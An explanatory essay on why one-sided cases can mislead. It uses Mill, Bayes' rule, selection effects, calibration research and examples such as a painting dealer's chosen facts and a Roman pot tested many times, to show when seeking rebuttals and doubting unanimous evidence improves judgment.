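# Why overwhelming cases can be wrong, and what seeking rebuttals does about it

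## The norm of hearing the other side, and how confidence is measured

People usually hear one side of an argument first. A reader may look for flaws in a persuasive book and find none, without having read any of its critics. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, ask how confident that reader is entitled to be. Psychologists of judgment ask how confident such readers actually become, and how often they are right. Much of the work on both questions bears on the old advice to look for the best reply before making up one's mind.

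In the Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's pseudohistory of the ancient world, when young. The book seemed so obviously correct that rebuttals hardly seemed worth looking for. Then Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed devastating, and the replies to the rebuttals, which seemed just as right. Each case felt unanswerable in turn, although they contradicted one another, and that feeling made checking the book seem less necessary.

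Velikovsky's book is a one-sided case, a set of arguments chosen because they support one conclusion. The norm is for readers of such cases to find the strongest available rebuttal and take it into account before settling on high confidence in a claim. A rebuttal is an argument that attacks a case, either by undermining its steps or by supporting the opposite conclusion. For example, a critic of a book on ancient chronology might show that its author misread a key inscription, or might present dated objects that don't fit the book's timeline.

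The norm applies only to high confidence, so a reader who has not yet found the critics may still think the book is probably right and act on that. This makes the norm weaker than a rule of suspending judgment. It also doesn't require treating the two sides as equally good, so a reader can study the critics and conclude that they are hopeless.

Some philosophers think that when two equally able and well-informed people disagree, both should revise their views until they agree. Kelly (2006), in *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, rejects this, holding that once a person has thoroughly scrutinized the evidence and arguments, the mere fact that such a peer disagrees does not undermine the person's conclusion. Someone who agrees with Kelly can still accept the norm of hearing the other side, because it demands more or less the thorough scrutiny that Kelly presupposes.

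Mentioning the other side's arguments does not satisfy the norm either if the person is not willing to change their conclusion. Nickerson (1998) points out in *Confirmation Bias* that debaters may bring up counterarguments only to expose their weaknesses.

### Mill's argument

The classic defence of hearing the other side is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). The second chapter is mainly an argument against silencing opinions, but Mill also supposes that the accepted opinion is true and asks what happens to people who hold it without ever hearing anyone contest it.

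In mathematics, Mill writes, "all the argument is on one side", and a student can understand a theorem without meeting anyone who denies it. But on any subject where people can reasonably differ, the truth depends on a balance between two sets of conflicting reasons. Even in natural science, some other explanation of the same facts is always possible, such as an earth-centred system of planets or the old theory that burning things give off phlogiston. Mill argues that people do not understand the grounds of their own explanation until they know why the rival one fails. Rebuttal matters even more in morals, politics and religion, where he reckons that three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists in explaining away whatever seems to favour its rivals.

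It follows that people who know only their own side are missing most of their own case. Their reasons may be good, and perhaps nobody has ever refuted them. But Mill says that a person who cannot answer the opposing reasons, or does not know what they are, "has no ground for preferring either opinion," and that the rational position is to suspend judgment. This requirement is stricter than the norm stated above.

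Mill also says that a listener must hear opposing reasons from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, because only such people present them in their most persuasive form. Hearing them from one's own teachers, who supply the refutation along with the objection, is not enough. Where no real opponents exist, Mill accepts an imagined devil's advocate as a substitute.

Mill grants, for the sake of argument, that most people have no time for this and could leave the objections to specialists. He replies that the specialists must still know the difficulties in their most puzzling form, and that nobody can tell whether their answers are satisfactory unless the objectors get a chance to say that they are not. Mill thinks someone who has sought out objections and held a position against them has "the only stable foundation for a just reliance on it," and he does not think the habit makes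 people indecisive.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Mill's "no ground" sounds like an exaggeration, because a good argument seems to give its reader some reason to believe the conclusion, even if the reader has heard nothing else. Probability theory helps to show how much of Mill's claim is right.

The tool is Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a claim before new evidence (the prior) to its probability afterwards (the posterior). The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

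posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, so the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4 after a positive result, a probability of about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 who test positive, or about 43%, are sick.

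The same calculation applies to the reader of the persuasive book, whose evidence is "I read it carefully and found no flaw." If the thesis is true, that outcome is quite likely, say 90%. The ratio compares this with the chance that the same reader would find no flaw in an equally skilful book whose thesis was false. If that chance is 30%, a reader who began at 20% confidence should move to 43%, the same result as in the medical test. If it is 85%, which is plausible for a layperson reading about Bronze Age chronology, the reader should move only to about 21%.

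A reader who has not looked at the critics has little basis for choosing between those two figures. The book's arguments are also filtered evidence, since the author chose which ones to include, and this tends to raise the second figure. So Mill had a point, because a reader who knows only one side has evidence but often can't tell how strong it is.

A milder verdict than Mill's is still possible. Discussions of evidence that a person does not possess often go back to thought experiments the philosopher Gilbert Harman published in 1973. According to Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, Harman took these cases to show that such evidence can prevent a belief from being knowledge while leaving it justified. On that reading, the book's admirer may reasonably believe the thesis and still not know it. This is compatible with the norm, because the norm concerns high confidence.

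A claim can be improbable even when the likelihood ratio in its favor is very large. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives an example in which a bullet comparison has a likelihood ratio of 10,000, but the gun is one of 100,000 equally likely candidates. The posterior odds that this gun fired the bullet are only about 1 to 10, though anyone who heard only the likelihood ratio would think it had.

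### Building a case without noticing

People tend to consider how well the evidence fits a favoured hypothesis and neglect how well it would fit if the hypothesis were false, which is the second half of the likelihood ratio. Nickerson reviews many experiments that show this. In some, participants drew coloured beads from a bag to work out its mix of colours. Drawing a particular colour could raise their confidence in a hypothesis even when that colour was equally probable whether the hypothesis was true or false. The likelihood ratio was 1, so the bead carried no information. Mind readers exploit the same neglect when they offer a client a character sketch that would fit almost anybody.

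Nickerson distinguishes between building a case deliberately and doing so unwittingly. Attorneys do it deliberately. A prosecutor gathers the evidence for guilt and a defence lawyer the evidence for innocence, and neither has promised to weigh everything impartially. People do it unwittingly when they select and interpret evidence in favour of what they already think, without meaning to be unfair and often without being aware of it. Psychologists usually call this confirmation bias. Nickerson concedes that the two are hard to tell apart in practice.

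One-sided case-building is harder for a reader to guard against when it is unwitting. Readers know to discount a lawyer's closing speech, but an author who has built a one-sided case without noticing will sincerely present it as a fair survey. Readers can also build such a case themselves, while reading honestly, by following up whatever seems to fit.

People can also mistake a one-sided argument for a good one. Nickerson cites work by Jonathan Baron in which many people rated one-sided arguments above two-sided ones. In Deanna Kuhn and colleagues' mock trial, jurors who used the evidence selectively to build one account of events were more confident in their decisions than jurors who spontaneously tried to weigh both sides.

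In a more recent experiment, *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 participants a hypothetical story about a possible merger. Some got all the relevant information and the others about half. Those with half still thought they knew enough to decide. Fletcher, in the news report *Think Your Opinion Must Be Right*, said they were more confident in their decision than the people who had read everything. Many of them were willing to change their minds once the researchers showed them the other side, so the missing information was at least part of the problem. But the dispute was made up and nobody had a stake in it, and people may be less willing to change beliefs they have held for years.

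The norm says "before" for a practical reason. In Guigon, Villeval and Dreher (2024), in *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, participants judged whether ambiguous news items were true and then chose whether to seek more information. Their confidence did not predict their accuracy, yet it was the main thing driving the choice, with less confident participants wanting more. A reader who waits to feel unsure before looking up the critics may therefore never look. (Whether the order of hearing should matter to a perfectly rational reader is a different question.)

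### Calibration, overconfidence and the Brier score

All of this assumes that people can be too confident. That is hard to show for a single belief, because someone who was 90% sure and turned out wrong may just have been unlucky, but it can be measured over many beliefs.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. Suppose a person makes 50 predictions and gives each an 80% chance. If 40 come true, the person is well calibrated. If only 30 do, the person was right 60% of the time and is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Overconfidence in this sense means stating probabilities more extreme than the person's record supports.

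In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's performance, wrongly ranking oneself above others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. They find the third kind, which they call overprecision, the most persistent, and it matters most for a reader of one-sided cases.

In the first study in *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017), 183 people guessed the weights of ten strangers from photographs, then gave a probability for each score they might have earned, from zero to ten. On average they put 46% on the score they thought most likely, but they were right 18% of the time. The same people were, if anything, too unsure about how others had scored, so a finding of overconfidence depends partly on what the researcher asks. *Do opinion leaders know more* (2026) surveyed 2,022 people, who judged nine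 statements about agriculture. It found that 51.7% were overconfident and more than a quarter were underconfident.

Weather forecasters met the problem early. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 forecasts of rain with what happened:

| Stated probability of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|
| 0–19% | 7% |
| 20–39% | 10% |
| 40–59% | 29% |
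| 60–79% | 40% |
| 80–100% | 50% |

Rain became more frequent as the stated probability rose, so the forecasts were informative. But when the forecasters said rain was at least 80% likely, it rained only half the time.

Brier wanted a single score that a forecaster could not improve by shading the numbers. The Brier score, in its usual modern form, is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where 1 stands for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. (Brier's original version added up the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure.)

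Under this rule, forecasters who overstate their confidence should expect a worse score. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.30 by claiming that rain is certain. Brier wrote that forecasters who hoped to beat the system with nothing but zeros and ones were fooling only themselves.

Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling wet days from dry ones, so it is a better test of whether hearing the other side helps.

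The person in the earlier example, who gave 80% to 50 predictions and saw 30 come true, scored 0.28. Saying 50% to everything, as someone might after deciding that there are always two sides, would have scored 0.25, and a flat 60% would have scored 0.24. Suppose instead that reading the critics had shown the person which predictions were shaky, so that 30 of them stayed at 80% and 24 of those came true, while the other 20 dropped to 30% and 6 of those came true. The score would have improved to 0.18. Most of the possible gain comes from learning which beliefs to doubt rather than from doubting all of them a bit more.

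## How selected arguments make a strong case for a false conclusion

Readers can tell which beliefs to doubt by asking how the arguments for them were selected. An advocate can badly mislead an audience using only true statements, by choosing which truths to mention.

Suppose twenty facts bear on whether a painting is genuine, such as the age of the canvas, the pigments and the entries in old sale catalogues. Each has a 60% chance of being favourable if the painting is genuine and a 40% chance if it is a forgery, independently of the others. The dealer selling the painting knows all twenty. If at least eight are favourable, the dealer shows a buyer eight of the favourable ones, picked at random, and says nothing about the rest.

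A naive buyer treats those eight facts as if they were the only ones. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and the eight ratios multiply to about 26. Starting from even odds, the buyer becomes 96% sure that the painting is genuine.

The buyer has misjudged the evidence, which includes the fact that a dealer looking for eight favourable facts found them. This often happens with forgeries too. A forgery has eight favourable facts on average, and the chance that it has at least eight is 0.584, compared with 0.979 for a genuine painting. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore 0.979/0.584, or about 1.7, so the buyer should be only 63% sure that the painting is genuine.

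Everything the dealer said was true, and each fact really did favour the painting. But the buyer can't see how many facts the dealer had to choose from, and the right answer depends heavily on that number:

| Facts the dealer could choose from | Likelihood ratio of being shown eight favourable ones | Probability that the painting is genuine, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.6 | 96% |
| 10 | 13.6 | 93% |
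| 15 | 3.7 | 79% |
| 20 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 30 | 1.05 | 51% |

With only eight facts in existence the dealer has selected nothing, and the naive calculation is correct. With thirty, nearly every forgery can supply eight favourable facts, so the sales pitch is worth almost nothing. (If the facts share a source of error, such as one laboratory that misdated everything, even the 96% is too high.)

### Yudkowsky's clever arguer

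Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, made a similar point without the arithmetic in his 2007 essay *The Bottom Line*. Two sealed boxes are up for auction, and one holds a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp make a box more or less likely to be the one with the diamond. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour B and leaves out the ones that favour A.

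The arguer wrote the conclusion before the reasons, so adding reasons above it can't make it more likely to be true. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a curious person who first lists all the signs on both boxes and then writes an estimate at the bottom, such as 85% for box B. The curious person would have written a different number if the signs had been different, whereas the clever arguer would have written the same conclusion.

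Yudkowsky is mainly worried about people who do this to themselves. Drivers who hear their brakes squeal but don't want to pay for new ones may start looking for reasons why the car is fine. Their safety depends on what made them choose that conclusion, which was their reluctance to pay, and the reasons they find afterwards don't change how well the brakes work.

A hired advocate's case is still some evidence for its conclusion. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, argues that a convincing argument is hard to make, and that for many false claims an arguer with ordinary resources can't make one. In the painting example, the dealer can't find eight favourable facts for about 42% of forgeries, so the likelihood ratio is 1.7 rather than 1.

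It also matters how the advocate came to take that side, which is the central question in *Against the Bottom Line*, another reply to the essay. Suppose one art dealer examines every painting honestly and takes on only those that pass, while another will sell anything. Both may give the same one-sided pitch, but the first dealer's deserves far more trust. A buyer can't tell them apart by how sincere they are, since people often come to believe a case by arguing it.

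A day after the first essay, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* turned to the listener, who hears only true statements but not all of them. Suppose a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favors heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, the likelihood ratio is 8 and the probability is 89%. If the speaker was reporting every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the probability is 6%.

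The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A game-show contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a prize, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. Whether the contestant should then switch to door 3 depends on the host's rule for opening doors. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, door 3 has a two-thirds chance of hiding the prize, so the contestant should switch. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, the two remaining doors are equally likely to hide the prize. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the prize, the contestant should stay with door 1.

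In the comments under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky described how a listener's confidence should change as the clever arguer talks. It starts at 50% and rises with each new point, because each point rules out the possibility that the arguer had already run out. It drops sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because the arguer evidently has no more points to make. One commenter added that confidence can fall sooner, because people usually lead with their best arguments and a weak opening suggests that nothing better will follow.

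This only works for listeners who know roughly how many good points there would be if the conclusion were true. Another commenter imagined a listener who knows nothing about what signs to expect on boxes, and could find no way to justify any change in that listener's belief. Most readers of a book on an unfamiliar subject are closer to that listener's position.

Yudkowsky also warns against ignoring unwelcome arguments on the grounds that the speaker may have selected them. People annoyed by a contrary argument usually know the subject already, including the best arguments for their own side, so they have no reason to suspect that the speaker is hiding something that would rescue their view, and they have to address the facts they were told. That suspicion makes more sense for someone hearing about a question for the first time and from only one side.

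### Coincidences and wide searches

An advocate can also make a one-sided case without hiding any particular fact, by searching through a huge number of facts and reporting a striking one. The line of latitude 29.9792458° N crosses the Great Pyramid of Giza, and its digits match the speed of light in a vacuum, 299,792,458 metres per second. The blog post *The Great Pyramid of Giza and the Speed of Light* (2026) confirms the match and puts the centre of the pyramid at 29.97917° N. The match must be a coincidence, because the pyramid is about four thousand years older than the metre.

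In *The Pyramid and the Garden* (2016), a Slate Star Codex post, Scott Alexander tried to work out how big a coincidence it is that the digits of the Great Pyramid's latitude in degrees match those of the speed of light in metres per second. The last three digits don't count, because the pyramid is far wider than the distances they describe. That leaves six matching digits, which Alexander treats as a one-in-a-million chance.

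But the people who found the match would have been just as pleased with many others, and Alexander counts each of these as another ticket in the same lottery. They could have used longitude instead of latitude (2 options). They could have expressed the speed of light in metres or cubits, and per second or per hour (4 options). The Sphinx would have done as well as the pyramid (2 options), and a latitude scale that ran to 100 degrees as well as ours (2 options). The decimal point could have gone in four places (4 options). Multiplying the options gives 128 tickets.

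Alexander then adds looser choices. The match could have involved the pyramid's height or width (3 options), Stonehenge (2 options), or another famous constant (4 options). That brings the total to 3,072 possible matches, with a chance of about 1 in 300 that at least one occurs by coincidence.

By then Alexander had no other way to explain the match away, and 1 in 300 would still count as a significant result in most sciences. He suspected that the mistake was counting only variations on the match that somebody had happened to find. A latitude of exactly 30 degrees would also have impressed people, as would stones in four colours that paired up like the bases in DNA. He was not confident that counting such possibilities would explain the rest of the coincidence.

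He left out that around 20,000 other lines of latitude also cross the pyramid, as the fact-checkers at Full Fact point out. This makes a large difference to the odds. People announced a match because the line crosses the building, so a line anywhere across its 230-metre base would have counted too. A randomly chosen latitude between the equator and the North Pole would cross the base about once in 43,000 tries, far more often than once in a million. By the same rough arithmetic, Alexander's 3,072 tickets would together have about a 1 in 14 chance of a win.

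Alexander thinks the same thing happens in serious research. Scientists often accept a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. The statistician Andrew Gelman calls the many ways researchers could reasonably have analysed their data a "garden of forking paths". Alexander borrows Gelman's example of a study which found that women were more likely to wear red or pink shirts on the most fertile days of their cycle. The researchers could have counted only red shirts, or only pink ones. They counted days 7 to 14 as fertile but could have defended days 6 to 15, and they could have looked only at unmarried women. Researchers can settle such questions after seeing the data without feeling that they are cheating.

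Alexander mentions a paper that lists 34 choices of this kind, and says that more than twenty tries make success all but certain. This is a little overstated, because twenty independent tries at a one-in-twenty chance produce at least one success 64% of the time, and it takes 59 tries to reach 95%. But choices multiply quickly, as they did with the pyramid. A wide enough search will nearly always find something, and the reader of the finished paper sees only what was found.

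Readers can't see the other possible coincidences that didn't occur. Alexander knew that the pyramid claim was false and looked for reasons, but still couldn't fully explain the coincidence. He concludes that when a published result looks wrong but he can't find the flaw, he shouldn't be quick to rule out the possibility that he has missed something.

### What a sceptical listener can infer from silence

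Economists have studied the same situation from the listener's side, and some of their results are much more hopeful. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can check. The buyer knows that the salesman earns more by selling more. Milgrom proves that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, and draws sensible conclusions from every report, the salesman will end up disclosing everything relevant.

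If sellers each have a certificate that grades their product from 1 to 10, and can show it or hide it, those with a 10 will show it. Buyers then know that a hidden grade is 9 at most, so sellers with a 9 do better by showing theirs too. The same reasoning applies to the 8s, the 7s and so on down, until only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain from showing their certificate. Buyers who understand this assume that any hidden grade is a 1, which gives sellers with higher grades a reason to show theirs.

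Suppose the buyer knows that there are twenty facts about the painting and that the dealer always shows every favourable one. If the dealer shows eight, the other twelve must be unfavourable. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.2, and the buyer's confidence should drop from 50% to 16%. So the same eight true facts can justify a confidence of 96%, 63% or 16%, depending on how the dealer chose them.

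Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest one shown. Books and speeches are a bit like this because they have limited room. A reader can learn something from the weakest argument in a long book, since an author with better ones would probably have used them.

These results depend on conditions that often fail outside the model. Milgrom assumes that the buyer can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know", and leaves aside the case where the buyer can't tell how much the seller knows. Readers usually can't tell how much an author knows. If a book on ancient chronology never mentions radiocarbon dates, the author may be hiding them or may not have any. Readers also need to know what the author wants them to believe, which is obvious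 with a salesman but less so with a historian.

Naive or badly informed listeners may do better with a second advocate. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. If the listener is sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the parties' preferences, competition may be unnecessary, because a sceptical listener can get that information from one advocate. If the listener is naive or badly informed, competition is not enough in general, but the listener needs less knowledge and sophistication when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

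The Wikipedia biography *Paul Milgrom* gives the conditions for a court. Both parties must have the same information and access to verifiable evidence that demonstrates the truth, and at least one must want the decision a naive judge would reach with all the facts.

A rival dealer can help the buyer of the painting a good deal. Suppose the rival knows the same twenty facts, wants the buyer to walk away, and shows eight unfavourable facts whenever there are that many. If both dealers can show eight facts, then between eight and twelve of the twenty are favourable. That is equally likely for a genuine painting and a forgery, so the buyer's confidence that the painting is genuine should return to 50%. If the rival can't find eight, the buyer's confidence should rise to 95%.

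This works because, for every fact, somebody has a motive to mention it. It fails if both dealers sell a lot of this painter's work and would rather not mention that a skilled forger has been at large. Yudkowsky thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are two boxes, but notes that real questions often have many sides. If neither advocate was hired to defend the right answer, the listener may never hear it.

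*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment on whether people are sceptical enough. In a simple game, a sender could disclose private information to a receiver or withhold it. Milgrom's reasoning predicts that senders will disclose nearly everything, but they disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Their stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and they withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence.

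Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders had held back. They apparently weren't just being careless, because their actions matched their stated beliefs. The finding applies to people who had not received repeated feedback, so experience may correct some of the problem. But someone who reads one persuasive book about the Bronze Age doesn't get the practice that soon teaches a repeat player of the game what silence tends to mean.

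### Predicting a jury's votes from one side of the case

The participants in Gehlbach and colleagues' merger experiment were not told that the case they saw was one-sided. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, found that their participants did not discount a one-sided case properly even after a very clear warning that it was one-sided.

They wrote short summaries of six legal disputes, based on real cases. In one, a drugstore manager told a union representative to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. The representative refused to leave, so the manager had him arrested for trespassing, and the representative sued for false arrest. The representative's side argued that the store had allowed these conversations for three years and only wanted to intimidate him. The store argued that the union contract gave the manager the right to insist that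 he stop.

In the first experiment, 137 students read the background to the cases. Some then acted as jurors, reading both sides' arguments and voting on each case. The others read one side's arguments or none. Everyone predicted how many out of twenty jurors had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true number. A narrower range meant more confidence. The researchers repeatedly told the students who read one side that the jurors had seen more. They also kept new facts out of the arguments, so a reader could have guessed most of the missing side from the background.

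The one-sided readers still leaned towards the side they had read. The third experiment repeated the test with 203 students, two of the cases, and videotaped actors who spoke for nearly four minutes a side. The gap was wider there:

| Average prediction of votes for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Saw only the plaintiff's side | Saw both sides | Saw only the defendant's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written arguments | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
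| Videotaped speeches | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

People who had seen one side gave slightly narrower ranges than the jurors, at 10.4 votes against 11.1 in the first experiment and 7.9 against 8.6 in the third. Their ranges should have been wider, because they faced all the uncertainty that the jurors faced and also had to guess at the missing arguments. They were no more accurate than the jurors, despite being more confident. In the first experiment, people who had read only the plaintiff's side missed the true share of votes by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the jurors, and people who had read only the defendant's side did as well as the jurors. In the third, the jurors were slightly more accurate, but the difference could have been chance.

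Brenner and colleagues suggest that people feel confident when their information is consistent. One side's arguments fit together, and hearing the other side's introduces conflict. The bias was largest when the jury was closely divided and when readers found both sides' arguments about equally persuasive. The missing side matters most in those disputes, but this pattern is based on only six cases.

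Jurors in the first experiment voted before they made their predictions, and voting might have changed how sure they felt. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they gave 54 students both sides' arguments and had only some of them vote. The students' prediction ranges averaged 8.8 votes whether or not they had voted.

In the fourth experiment, 149 students read one side of each of two cases. Half made their predictions as before. The other half first said whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had just read. In the first group, predictions were 7.1 votes higher from students who had seen only the plaintiff's side than from those who had seen only the defendant's. The gap was 2.7 votes among students who answered the question first.

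The students who answered the question rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker than the side they had read. So they had mostly failed to think about the missing arguments until someone asked, rather than having a low opinion of them.

This is a big effect for a remedy that takes so little effort, but it has limits. A smaller gap means that the two groups agreed more, and the researchers did not report whether their predictions were also closer to the jury's actual votes. The students were also predicting other students' opinions, not which side was legally right. And a reader of a real one-sided case may be missing facts that nobody could guess from the background, and a question about relative strength can't supply them.

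Sixty per cent of the same students thought seeing both sides would have made them more confident, 15% expected no change and 25% expected to be less confident. Most of them therefore recognised that missing evidence should lower confidence, even though the ranges in the other experiments had shown the opposite effect.

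## Why more agreeing evidence can stop adding certainty

The dealer in the painting example misled the buyer by choosing which facts to show. An honest dealer who shows every fact can mislead a buyer too. Suppose eighteen of the twenty facts indicate that the painting is genuine, but ten of those come from a laboratory whose badly adjusted equipment would have passed a forgery too. Those ten results are no evidence that the painting is genuine, so the buyer has only eight facts in its favour.

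Multiplying likelihood ratios, as the naive buyer did, is correct only if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning how one item of evidence turned out would not help us predict the others. The accounts of two people who watched a robbery from different windows may be close to independent in this sense. But if two newspapers copied the same agency report, their stories are not independent, and the second adds almost nothing to the first.

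A hidden failure is a fault that would make all the evidence agree whether or not the claim is true. It is harder to notice than copying, which is often easy to spot, because the items look independent until somebody finds the fault.

### The Roman pot

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary case. Archaeologists in Britain dig up a Roman-era pot and want to know whether it came from Britain or Italy, which are equally likely at first. A laboratory test looks for a trace element found in British clay. The test is wrong 30% of the time, so it is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones.

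Each positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If nothing else affected the results, five positive results in a row would make the archaeologists 98.6% sure that the pot was British, and twenty would give odds of about 23 million to 1.

But a few potteries added large amounts of the same element to their clay. Their pots make up 1% of those found, half of them British and half Italian, and they test positive 90% of the time wherever they came from. So there are four kinds of pot:

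| Kind of pot | Share of all pots | Chance of n positive results in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary British | 49.5% | 0.7ⁿ |
| Ordinary Italian | 49.5% | 0.3ⁿ |
| Contaminated British | 0.5% | 0.9ⁿ |
| Contaminated Italian | 0.5% | 0.9ⁿ |

To apply Bayes' rule, multiply each share by the chance beside it. The probability that the pot is British is the total for the two British kinds divided by the total for all four:

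P(British) = (0.495 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.005 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.495 × 0.7ⁿ + 0.495 × 0.3ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ)

| Positive results in a row | Probability that the pot is contaminated | Probability that it is British |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 | 2% | 70% |
| 3 | 4% | 91% |
| 5 | 7% | 95% |
| 10 | 20% | 90% |
| 20 | 75% | 62% |
| 30 | 97% | 51% |

The first few positive results mostly rule out ordinary Italian pots, which would produce five in a row only about once in 400 tries. Once that possibility is nearly eliminated, each further positive result makes contamination a little more probable, because a contaminated pot is more likely than an ordinary British one to test positive again. By the sixteenth, the pot is more likely to be contaminated than not. A contaminated pot is as likely to be Italian as British, so the archaeologists' confidence that the pot is British falls back towards 50%.

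A few negative results would have been reassuring. In the same model, 14 positives and 6 negatives make it 99.8% likely that the pot is British, because a test with a 30% error rate should, on average, give that split on a British pot. Such a test would rarely give twenty positives out of twenty. Similarly, Gregor Mendel's plant-breeding results have been controversial since the early twentieth century because they match his predictions suspiciously well.

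The fall to 50% depends on the details of the contamination. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 80% instead. If the test still worked on contaminated pots, but less well, confidence would dip and then climb towards certainty, because enough weak results can settle the question once the archaeologists know they are weak. More tests are useless only when the fault removes all the information from their results.

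### Unanimous witnesses and judges

The same calculation applies to police line-ups. Gunn and colleagues take their error rates from a 1994 experiment in which volunteers watched a staged crime and then tried to pick out the perpetrator. When the perpetrator was in the line-up, they identified him or her 52% of the time. When the perpetrator was absent, 80% still picked somebody, so in a line-up of six an innocent suspect would be chosen about 13% of the time.

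Now suppose that 1% of line-ups are badly biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description or because an officer steers the witnesses. In these line-ups, 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If the odds of guilt start even and every witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt peaks at 94% after three witnesses, then falls to 92% after four, 59% after ten and 52% after thirteen.

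Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are slightly weaker evidence than three.

The 95% ceiling assumes even odds of guilt at the start. If the suspect's fingerprints were at the scene, the starting probability is higher, and three witnesses could then take it well past 95%. The model also treats a line-up as either perfectly fair or heavily biased, with any bias affecting every witness. Real line-ups are surely more mixed, but Gunn and colleagues say they lack the data to model milder biases. However, they suspect that a bias rate of 1% or less is too optimistic.

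Once several witnesses agree, checking the line-up is more useful than finding another witness. The police could show it to people who never saw the crime. If far more than one in six of them pick the suspect from a six-person line-up, something about the line-up reveals who the suspect is.

Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, a court that tried most capital cases with 23 judges, could convict if at least 13 voted for guilt, but the defendant went free if all 23 did. The Talmud explains that the court had to put off sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues add a statistical justification. Using error rates from modern juries and assuming a 1% chance of biased proceedings, they calculate that a unanimous vote leaves the probability of guilt at only about 59%, while a 17 to 6 vote for guilt would be nearly conclusive. They concede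 that the exact figures are unlikely to be right because judges talk to one another.

Encryption software often needs to check whether a large number is prime. Each round of a common test lets a non-prime number through at most one time in four, so passing 64 rounds should cut the risk of error to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But Gunn and colleagues estimate that over a month, an ordinary computer has about a 1 in 4 trillion chance of a memory error that makes the program accept every number. That is more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated risk. Running more rounds doesn't reduce the risk of such a memory error, but error-correcting memory removes nearly all of it.

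### The chance that the argument itself is flawed

A single argument can have a hidden failure too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to make of a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The report's authors have really estimated the risk on the assumption that their argument is sound. To get the overall risk, a reader has to add the possibility that it isn't:

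P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means the catastrophe happens, A means the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in a million. The risk if the argument is sound adds almost nothing, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far better explanation than bad luck.

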